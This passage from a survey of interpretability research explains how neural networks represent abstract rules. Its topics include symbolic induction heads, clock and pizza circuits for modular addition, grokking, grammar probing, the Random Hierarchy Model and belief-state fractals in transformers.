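The first two types mostly represent roles, but the outputs of the abstraction heads also retain some token information. A decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was still more than 98% accurate with a completely different set. The roles therefore seem to have a consistent code in one part of the output, alongside token information in other parts.

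The main experiments leave open whether the model represents a variable or just a label for the whole pattern. With only ABA and ABB, the third item has role A exactly when the rule is ABA, so knowing the item's role is equivalent to knowing the rule. The symbolic induction heads also overlap heavily (a correlation of 0.86) with heads that earlier work had identified as producing function vectors, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Yang and colleagues take this overlap to mean that function vectors can carry out symbolic computation, but it would also fit the simpler reading that the heads store a task label.

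Twelve other models were also tested. The Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models completed the patterns almost perfectly after ten examples, and all of them had the three types of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models, from 2019, did poorly. They had heads of the second and third types but few or no symbol abstraction heads.

The same three stages appeared in letter-string analogies (if "i j k" becomes "i j l", what does "b c d" become?) and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. The models used many of the same heads for letter strings as for ABA and ABB, but largely different ones for verbal analogies. So they seem to use a similar method for all three tasks rather than a single circuit.

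### Training networks on the patterns alone

Small networks can learn such patterns. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), a two-layer model learned an abstract template and produced new sequences that followed it. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Melody Li and Taylor Webb trained networks from scratch, varying the training data and network design to find out what makes the mechanism develop.

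Each prompt had one complete example and two more tokens, such as "iac ilege iac ks ixe", where the answer is "ks". Most of the networks had the same design as GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer.

Li and Webb measured whether a network had a general representation of the roles by trying to swap them. They averaged the vector at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. As with binding tags, the difference between these averages, e_B − e_A, isolates the effect of the rule. They then changed the vector z at the third token of a new ABA prompt, at every layer at once:

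z_new = z − e_A + e_B

If the swap works, the network should treat "iac ilege iac" as an ABB example and answer "ixe". The flip rate is the proportion of prompts for which the network gives exactly the answer the opposite rule requires.

| What varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Tokens with a fixed role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
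| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

In the first row, networks trained on few examples had only memorised them and failed on new prompts. In the second row, every token has a fixed role in training, so half of them occur only as A and half only as B. A network can then learn which tokens are As instead of comparing tokens with each other. These networks were almost perfect on ordinary test prompts, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the lack of a general representation. When the roles were reversed at test time, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those with a larger vocabulary passed even though their tokens also had fixed roles in training.

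In the last row, both the number of rules and their length change. The two rules were ABA and ABB, but the ten rules were five-item patterns such as ABCBA, so the length of the examples may account for some of the difference.

Li and Webb took these measurements when the networks first reached 95% accuracy. With much longer training, the flip rate also rose sharply in the networks with 50 or 100 tokens, a delay similar to grokking. Low diversity therefore delayed the general solution but did not prevent it. Capacity also mattered. With 50 tokens, a two-layer network had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate, while the 12-layer network was at 0%. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

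### A rotation instead of two kinds of head

The trained transformers developed symbol abstraction heads in their first layer but neither of the other two types. Li and Webb propose that the transformers apply the rule by rotating part of the vector at the final token. Early layers store the two query tokens there in separate subspaces, and the output is always read from the same subspace. The rule determines whether later layers rotate the vector before the output is read.

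Suppose the vector is (3, 5), where 3 stands for "ks" and 5 stands for "ixe", and the network reads its output from the second number. For ABB, the network leaves the vector unchanged and reads 5. For ABA, it rotates the vector by 90 degrees to (−5, 3) and reads 3.

To test this, Li and Webb trained probes to pick out the correct answer on prompts with one rule, then used them on prompts with the other rule. In the first five layers, the probes always picked the token with the same role as in training, which is the wrong answer under the new rule. In the last five layers, they always picked the correct answer. The network therefore converts a code for roles into a code for the answer between these two sets of layers. A rotation would produce this change, but so would other operations, and Li and Webb did not intervene on the rotation.

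They next removed features of the transformer that might help it to handle roles. The networks had a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens:

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate weights for each position in the layers outside attention | 100% |
| The same matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| A small network in place of the inner product | About 90% |
| Multi-layer perceptron without attention | 100% |

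The perceptron needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer, but it depended similarly on the variety of the data. Its flip rate isn't directly comparable to the transformer's because a perceptron has no separate vector for the third token, so Li and Webb had to add the difference to its entire hidden vector. The result shows that the perceptron has a general code for the rule, but not that the code belongs to any particular item. How the perceptron works is still unknown.

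They also trained networks on pairs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", followed by a name, and swapped the binding IDs. Both the transformer and the perceptron had a flip rate of 100%. The transformer's rate fell to 44% when each token appeared in training only as a name or only as an attribute, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five.

These results only partly answer Marcus. The prompts combined tokens in new ways, but the networks already had a trained vector for each token. The infants were tested on syllables they had not heard earlier in the experiment. But they had months of experience with speech sounds, so a network that starts with useful vectors may be a fairer comparison than one that has never encountered the items in any form.

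The small networks are better evidence of what is possible than of what happens in large language models. GPT-2 Small had no detectable symbol abstraction heads, but a network of the same design developed them when Li and Webb trained it on varied patterns, so neither size nor architecture explains why GPT-2 Small lacked them. But GPT-2 Small learned from ordinary web text, and nobody has shown that more varied text would have produced these heads. Li and Webb reproduced only one of the three types of head found in large models. They suspect the other two require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but have not yet tested this.

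### Same or different in images

ABA and ABB both depend on recognising that two items are the same. This is fairly easy in text, because two occurrences of a token start with the same vector. In an image, a network has to work out the properties of each object before it can compare them.

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied how vision transformers represent the relations "same" and "different". They used objects with 16 possible shapes and 16 possible colours. In the simpler task, the network decides whether two objects in an image match in both shape and colour. In the harder one, it decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. A pair of identical red circles and a pair of identical blue squares count as "same", and so do two pairs of mismatched objects. CLIP and DINOv2, two models pretrained on large sets of images, reached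 at least 97% accuracy on both tasks after further training.

In CLIP, attention heads in the first half of the network mostly moved information within each object. Heads in the middle layers then compared the two objects in a pair and, in the harder task, the two pairs with each other. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual and relational stages.

They tested the perceptual stage with distributed alignment search. Given a red circle and a blue circle, they replaced the part of the blue circle's vectors that encodes colour with the corresponding part from a red object. The model's answer changed from "different" to "same". They could swap shape in the same way without affecting colour. These swaps worked in the early layers but did no better than chance from layer 5 onwards.

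For the relational stage, linear probes trained to classify pairs as same or different gave one direction for each answer. Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 made the model treat it as mismatched, while adding the "same" direction had little effect. The directions worked for pairs with many different shapes and colours, so at this layer CLIP has a representation of sameness that doesn't depend on the particular objects.

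The comparison itself is less general. Lepori and colleagues gave both objects in a pair the same invented colour vector and checked whether the model judged them to be the same. It usually did if the vector was the sum of two known colours, and less often if it was a blend of two. It rarely did if each number in the vector was drawn separately from the range of known values, and never if the vector was completely random. An equality test in a computer program would have judged every pair to be the same. Random vectors are a harsh test, though, because the early layers might never produce anything like them, even for a new colour.

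Models that separated shape from colour more cleanly tended to be more accurate on test images with entirely new shapes and colours. This comparison covers at most six models, which also differed in their amount of training data.

Lepori and colleagues then trained networks from scratch on only a limited set of shape-colour combinations. They also trained some of these networks to keep shape and colour separate, some to attend first within objects and then between them, and some to do both.

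| Task | Extra training | Test accuracy | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Two objects | Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Two objects | Attention in stages | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs | Separate shape and colour | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs | Attention in stages | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Two pairs | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

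Either kind of extra training was enough for two objects, but the networks needed both for two pairs. On the two-pair task, training attention alone raised accuracy on the training images to 66.1% but did not improve it on new ones. Even the best network for this task lost about 17 points of accuracy when familiar shapes appeared in unfamiliar colours.

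## What do networks represent when arithmetic or a grammar generates their data?

A network can detect the pattern ABA by checking whether two tokens match. Other rules are harder to recover from the data they produce. For example, a table of sums contains the answers but not the rule for adding, and a text doesn't mark where its phrases begin and end. Researchers study this problem by training networks on artificial data, where they know the generating rule exactly and can look for its variables inside the network.

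### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. One way to calculate this is to add rotations. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 60, which is 2.

A network can store the number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle of one step (30 degrees on the clock). Two trigonometric identities then give the point for the sum:

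cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The point for 9 is (0, −1) and the point for 5 is (−0.87, 0.5). The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The result is the point (0.5, 0.87), which lies at 60 degrees. The four products in the identities are the entries of the outer product of the two points, so this method needs the same kind of multiplication as a tensor product.

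To read out the answer, the network gives each candidate c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Each candidate answer's score is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, so a single linear layer can compute it. For 9 + 5, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this method in a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate token with no built-in connection to its neighbours, and the training data contained only questions and correct answers.

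The transformer used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On circle k, one step is k × 360/113 degrees. A single circle would separate the answers poorly. For example, on circle 14, a wrong answer that is 8 too high is 112/113 of a full turn from the right answer (14 × 8 = 112), so it scores 0.998 instead of 1. On circle 35, the same wrong answer is nearly opposite the right one and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one only 1.4.

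Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output increased the error considerably, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. They ran a similar test on ten directions in the space of the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The network did better than before when they kept only these directions, and worse than random guessing when they removed them.

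Standard theory about classifiers doesn't predict a circle. Networks that sort inputs into unrelated categories tend to place the categories at equal distances from each other, an arrangement called neural collapse. With 113 answers, this would take 112 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that the circle needs only two dimensions and preserves the order of the numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same identities in a network that doesn't read tokens, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

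### Grokking

The transformer that learned addition modulo 113 soon answered all its training examples correctly but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on those pairs rose sharply to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delay is the standard example of grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had been learning the rule for a long time before the sharp rise. They measured how well it did with only the five final frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the examples without using these frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it built up the rotation method and relied less and less on memory, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only between passes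 9,400 and 14,000, when the network removed what it had memorised.

Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero throughout training, drives this change. It favours whichever method gives confident answers with the smallest weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the rotation method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. If so, memorising should need smaller weights than the rotation method when the training set is below a certain size. The paper confirmed the surprising consequence that a network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalise if training continues on a small enough set of examples. In the experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never grokked. Networks trained on enough of the pairs learned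 the rule without any delay.

### The clock and the pizza

The identities require the network to multiply one input by the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when a transformer's attention weights are constant. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and found a second method, which they called the "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" described above.

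The pizza method also starts with points on a circle but takes their average. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150, so their average lies at 210 degrees, half as far from the centre as the original points. The average of 1 and 1 is at 30 degrees, on the same straight line through the centre. All pairs that add up to 2 on the clock have their average on this line, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the average, and it can do so with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

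This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The average of 1 and 7 is at the centre of the clock, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. An odd number such as 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still have averages close to the centre. The two methods therefore predict different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

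The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the average from the centre. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A single circle gave the right answer for only 33% of pairs, but the three main circles together reached 91%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention behaved more like a clock, and some networks used several methods at once.

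Later work disputes how much this difference matters. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and multi-layer perceptrons all follow the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so the networks use a looser version. Each neuron responds only when the answer falls on one part of one circle, and the answer is the number that fits the active neurons for all the circles.

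McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of circles needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found that trained clocks, pizzas and perceptrons closely matched this prediction. They accept that the low-level computation can still differ, so their result doesn't contradict the formulas above. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons for each circle as a group, across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that the representations in the two kinds of transformer are geometrically equivalent. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two therefore depends partly on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

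### From addition to other operations

Networks can also learn modular multiplication, but early studies found no simple pattern in it because the learned vectors seemed to use every frequency at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those studies looked for the wrong frequencies. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except zero. Multiplying 2 by 6 is therefore the same as adding their exponents, 2 and 3, and taking the fifth power, which is 5. If researchers arrange the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the learned vectors again use only a few frequencies. The Othello model's board had looked non-linear for a similar reason.

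Addition and multiplication give the same result in either order, but many operations don't. Swapping the first two cards of A B C and then the last two gives B C A, while making the swaps in the opposite order gives C A B. Shuffles still form a group, which means that any two shuffles combine into another one, the way successive shuffles are bracketed doesn't matter, one shuffle changes nothing, and every shuffle has an inverse that undoes it.

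*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks learn such operations by generalising the rotation method. Each element g of the group gets a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). (Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation, in a different sense from a network's vectors.) To answer, the network gives each candidate c the score

trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the three matrices then cancel out. If the matrices are rotations in two dimensions, it equals 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the clock's score.

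*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) found that in networks trained to combine shuffles of five or six cards, almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, each for a particular set of shuffles called a coset. One coset, for example, contains all the shuffles that move the third card to fifth place. If the first shuffle moves the third card to second place, and the next moves whatever card is in second place to fifth, then the combined shuffle moves the third card to fifth place, wherever the other cards go. A few partial facts like this are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

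The two accounts are hard to separate because they overlap mathematically. For example, whether a shuffle moves the third card to fifth place is also one entry of the matrix that carries out the shuffle. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that the coset account has shortcomings and proposes a third account. It also sets a stricter test, which is that researchers should be able to use a correct explanation to prove that a network is accurate without trying every possible input. The new account gave useful proofs for most of the trained networks.

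In June 2026, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues) proved part of the matrix account for every finite group. The proof covers a two-layer network whose neurons square their input, which supplies the necessary multiplication because (x + y)² contains the term 2xy. Starting from random weights, each neuron almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation (a set of matrices that can't be split into smaller ones) and its complex conjugate. For modular addition, each neuron settles on one circle.

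The proof covers an idealised form of training on the complete table of answers, so it can't explain how networks generalise to new pairs. He and colleagues also explain the trained network fully only for groups in which order doesn't matter, where the neurons spread evenly over all the possible circles. McCracken and colleagues found that networks learn far fewer circles when they have trainable token vectors or more layers, as language models do.

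### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models use circles to add, although ordinary sums don't wrap around and the models learn addition from text that is mostly about other things. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Tianyi Zhou and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL after training it further on addition. Some parts of the model estimated the size of the answer. Others performed modular addition, for example to determine whether the answer was odd or even. Models trained on addition from scratch learned only to estimate and were less accurate, unless they started with number vectors from a pretrained model.

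In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described the combined code as a helix. Each number has one coordinate that grows with its size and a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They found this code in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and showed through activation patching that it affects the answers. To add 36 and 59, a model could use the circle of ten to find the last digit. On that circle, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324, and their sum, less a full turn, is 180 degrees, the position of 5. If the size coordinate puts the answer in the nineties, the answer is 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use a version of the clock method, but they couldn't identify exactly how the neurons carry out the rotation.

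Other studies describe the neurons as working more like a collection of lookups. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. One path estimated the size of the answer, while another combined the final digits, 6 and 9, to get the answer's final digit, 5. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models add up the effects of many neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern such as a range of answers or a particular remainder. These findings are compatible with a helix, because a set of neurons that each respond to one part of a circle can produce a rotation.

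### Grammars and their hidden symbols

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of what surrounds it. For example:

- S → NP chase NP
- NP → dogs
- NP → friends of NP

We start with S and apply rules until only words remain. One possible result is "friends of dogs chase dogs", which has this tree:

```
S
├── NP
│   ├── friends of
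│   └── NP
│       └── dogs
├── chase
└── NP
    └── dogs
```

The words that come from a single symbol form a constituent. Two constituents, "dogs" and "friends of dogs", end at the first "dogs". The symbols S and NP never appear in the text, so a network trained on such sentences has to infer them if it represents them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers of the same design as GPT-2 Small on strings from much harder grammars. In the five hardest, each string is generated in six rounds of replacement, each rule replaces one symbol with two or three, and each level below the top has only three symbols. The strings are usually a few hundred digits long and contain only 1, 2 and 3. Parts of them are ambiguous. In one grammar, for example, "1 2" can be a complete constituent or the beginning of "1 2 1", and only the wider context determines which.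 The hardest grammar allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings, too many to memorise, but the transformers learned to produce valid strings most of the time.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the hidden symbols by training linear probes on the last layer to predict the symbol above each digit at every level of the tree. The table gives the accuracy for the hardest grammar. DeBERTa is a BERT-type model that they trained to fill in missing digits in the same strings.

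| Level of the hidden symbol | Transformer with rotary positions | DeBERTa | Untrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the digits | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Next level up | 97.7% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| Middle | 95.2% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| Next level up | 93.3% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Just below the top | 94.2% | 77.5% | 68.6% |

The trained transformer scores far above the untrained one at every level, so it represents the hidden symbols. DeBERTa does worse near the top of the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest this is because it can usually fill in a missing digit from about 20 nearby ones, without working out the larger constituents.

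The probes in the table could combine information from the whole string. For the transformers that generate text, a probe was also accurate when it read only the vector at a constituent's last digit, or at the digits next to it. These models can't identify a constituent with certainty until they have read all of it, so the end is the earliest place where they could store the symbol. In a further experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each digit with a random token from a large set, much as "noun" can stand for many words. The vectors for tokens from the same set clustered together, so the models had also learned the word classes.

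### Comparison with dynamic programming

Computer scientists usually analyse such strings with dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem, stores the results and combines them. For a grammar, DP(i, j, A) records whether the symbol A can produce the items from position i + 1 to position j. Under the rule A → B C, if B can produce items k + 1 to i and C can produce items i + 1 to j, then A can produce items k + 1 to j.

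A transformer that worked this way would need to store the result for B near position i, where B ends. At position j, it would then need to attend to position i to combine B with C. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the hidden symbols are readable at the ends of constituents, and that attention from the end of one constituent goes disproportionately to the end of the adjacent one. They first subtracted the average attention for each distance, so this isn't just a preference for nearby tokens.

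They call this strong evidence for a method like dynamic programming. But they didn't test it with causal interventions on the stored symbols, so the evidence is weaker than for modular addition. Their results also show that attention to boundaries isn't essential. They trained two more models in which attention depended only on distance, so it couldn't respond to boundaries. Probes found the hidden symbols in these models about as accurately as in the others, and the models generated valid strings fairly well, though not as well as the best models.

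### Predicting a masked word

If each rule has a probability, a related procedure called the inside-outside algorithm calculates how likely each constituent is. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, compared it with what BERT-style models learn. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that the symbol A produces exactly the words from i to j. The algorithm calculates it from shorter stretches of text:

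α(A, i, j) = Σ Pr[A → B C] · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k + 1, j)

The sum covers every pair of symbols B and C and every place k where the stretch could divide. For example, if A → B C has a probability of 0.5, B produces the first part with probability 0.4 and C produces the second with probability 0.1, that combination adds 0.02 to the sum. The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the probability of all the words around the stretch, with A in its place. The product of the inside and outside probabilities shows how strongly the whole sentence supports A over that stretch.

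BERT learns by predicting masked words, which requires the outside probabilities. To predict the missing word in "friends of ___ chase dogs", the best method works out how well each hidden symbol fits the gap and then how often that symbol produces each word. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can do better on text from such a grammar. The proof doesn't show that trained networks use the algorithm, since any other way of computing the same probabilities would predict the words equally well.

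They also asked whether a transformer of realistic size could run it. A grammar based on a standard collection of English sentences has about 1,600 hidden symbols. For a 25-word sentence, their exact construction needs about 1,600 attention heads per layer, 80,000 numbers per vector and 50 layers, whereas BERT has 12 heads, 768 numbers and 12 layers. By keeping only the most common symbols and compressing their probabilities, they reduced this to 15 heads per layer and about 1,000 numbers per vector. The score for how well the predicted constituents match the correct ones fell from 78.8 to 71.3 out of 100, while a simple baseline stayed below 40. The smaller version still needs 50 layers, so BERT couldn't run it in the same way.

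Zhao and colleagues then trained models on sentences generated by the grammar. Probes recovered approximate parse trees and the probabilities that the inside-outside algorithm assigns to each constituent. These probabilities are a kind of belief state, an ideal observer's estimate of the hidden structure. Because the artificial sentences have structure but no meaning, the probes could not have relied on word meanings, as structural probes on natural sentences might in part.

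### How many layers a grammar needs

The exact construction by Zhao and colleagues needs about two layers for every word, because it handles stretches of one length at a time. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the number of layers can instead depend on the depth of the tree. For a grammar of depth d, its transformer has d attention layers followed by 5d + 7 ordinary layers. Each attention layer moves one level up the tree by gathering the parts of a constituent, and the neurons then look up the symbol that produces them.

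The new construction needs far fewer layers because the length of a sentence can grow exponentially with the depth of its tree. With six levels and up to three parts per rule, a sentence can have 729 words. The new construction would then need 6 + 37 = 43 layers, compared with 1,457 for the older one. But the older construction works for any grammar of this kind and calculates exact probabilities, while the new one only has to give almost no probability to words that can't come next.

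The new proof excludes recursive rules, such as NP → friends of NP, and requires all the rules for a given symbol to have the same length. The grammars used by Allen-Zhu and Li break the second condition. The number of neurons also grows with the number of possible tree shapes, and Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the bound loose for real languages. Their construction gives each hidden symbol its own place in a low-dimensional part of the vector, which is consistent with linear probes finding these symbols. But it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

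### The Random Hierarchy Model

A network could represent a grammar and still need an impossible number of examples to learn it. Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues studied this question in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), using artificial data that they called the Random Hierarchy Model. To build an example:

1. Choose a class, which the network will later have to predict. Suppose there are eight.
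2. Replace the class with a pair of symbols. Each class has, say, four pairs that can stand for it, and one is chosen at random.
3. Replace each of these symbols with one of its own four pairs, and continue for a fixed number of levels.

The rules are drawn at random once and fixed for all examples. No pair can stand for two different symbols, so these strings are much less ambiguous than those of Allen-Zhu and Li. With four levels, each string has 16 symbols and involves 15 choices, each among four pairs, so there are 8 × 4¹⁵, or about 8.6 billion, possible strings.

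A deep network needs only a tiny fraction of them. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the number of training examples it needs grows roughly as

P* ≈ n_c · mᴸ

where n_c is the number of classes, m is the number of interchangeable pairs for each symbol, and L is the number of levels. Here this gives 8 × 4⁴ = 2,048, although the formula predicts how the number grows rather than its exact value. Networks with one hidden layer did far worse, and the number of examples they needed grew with the total number of possible strings.

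Deep networks need so few examples because they learn which pairs are interchangeable. Suppose "1 4" and "6 2" both stand for the symbol A. The class can influence these pairs only through A, so both are equally good evidence for any given class. A network that learns this can treat the two pairs as the same. Once it does so for all pairs, a string of 16 symbols becomes a string of eight, and the remaining problem has one fewer level and needs only a quarter as many examples. The lowest level therefore determines how many examples the network needs. In a small sample, chance variation hides the link between a pair and the class, and P* is about the number of examples at which the link becomes detectable.

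To check that networks learn in this way, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped interchangeable pairs in the input and measured how much the hidden layers changed. The swaps changed the representation considerably in networks trained on too few examples, but had little effect once the number of examples passed P*. Accuracy on new strings rose at about the same point. In a 2024 paper, Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart extended the analysis to networks that predict the next token. With larger training sets, these networks can detect the weaker links between tokens that are further apart, and so identify hidden symbols higher up the tree.

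### Symmetry and tree position

These networks learned angles and hidden symbols without being given labels for either, because both let them ignore differences that don't affect the answer. For example, 9 + 5 and 1 + 1 are interchangeable in addition modulo 12, just as "dogs" and "friends of dogs" are in the three-rule grammar.

Networks represent arithmetic and grammar differently because the rules that generate the data are different. In arithmetic modulo 12, adding 1 moves every number to the next one and returns to the start after 12 steps, just as rotating a circle by a twelfth of a turn does to 12 evenly spaced points on it. No such operation connects the hidden symbols of a grammar, so there is no reason to arrange them in a circle. To continue a string, a model needs information about which constituents have ended and where, and it stores this information at the positions where they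 end.

The two kinds of data also differ in how well part of an input predicts the answer. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a single pair of symbols is weak evidence for the class, and a network can start from such evidence and work up the tree. In modular addition, knowing only one of the two numbers leaves every answer equally likely. A network therefore has to learn to combine both numbers, which may be one reason why it memorises first.

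## What do networks represent when a hidden random process generates their data?

The hidden symbols of a grammar form a tree over the whole string. In a simpler process, a hidden state changes randomly over time and influences each symbol as it appears. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer has to keep a running estimate of that state.

### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model has hidden states and visible symbols. The probabilities of emitting each symbol and moving to each state depend only on the current state. For example, suppose someone repeatedly flips one of two coins and announces only the results. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 20%. After each flip, the person keeps the same coin with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches.

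The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. If both coins are equally likely at first and the first flip is heads, the weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for B. The probability that the coin was A is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.818. The person may then switch coins, so the probability that the next coin is A is 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1 = 0.755.

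A matrix can perform both steps at once. For each symbol x, the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where η is the current belief, written as a row, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is therefore the sum of the numbers in the numerator, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The matrix for heads has rows (0.81, 0.09) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by it gives (0.415, 0.135), and dividing by 0.55 gives (0.755, 0.245), as before.

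The order of the symbols matters. The probability of coin A is 0.322 after heads then tails, but 0.509 after tails then heads. The latest flip counts for more because the person may have switched coins since the earlier one.

### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that learns only to predict the next symbol also represents belief states. Their main example was Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. In one version, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. The resulting state then emits its own symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2.

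The three probabilities in a belief add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each of the three symbols updates beliefs differently, moving the points in its own way. Applying the three updates to the set of all reachable beliefs produces three smaller, distorted copies of the set, which together make up the whole set. The set is therefore a fractal, with similar patterns at ever smaller scales.

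Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three probabilities. The points it produced closely resembled the predicted fractal. A map with 64 inputs might produce a convincing picture by chance, so they ran several controls:

- The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the network's design didn't create it.
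- A map fitted on 20% of the data reproduced the fractal on the other 80%.
- When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map put every point near the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief, so these results can't show whether the network represents beliefs or only predictions. In a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, different beliefs can give the same prediction. After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that must be 0 if the network saw "01", while it is 1 three times out of four if the network saw "10". A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit would lose this difference and predict worse one step later.

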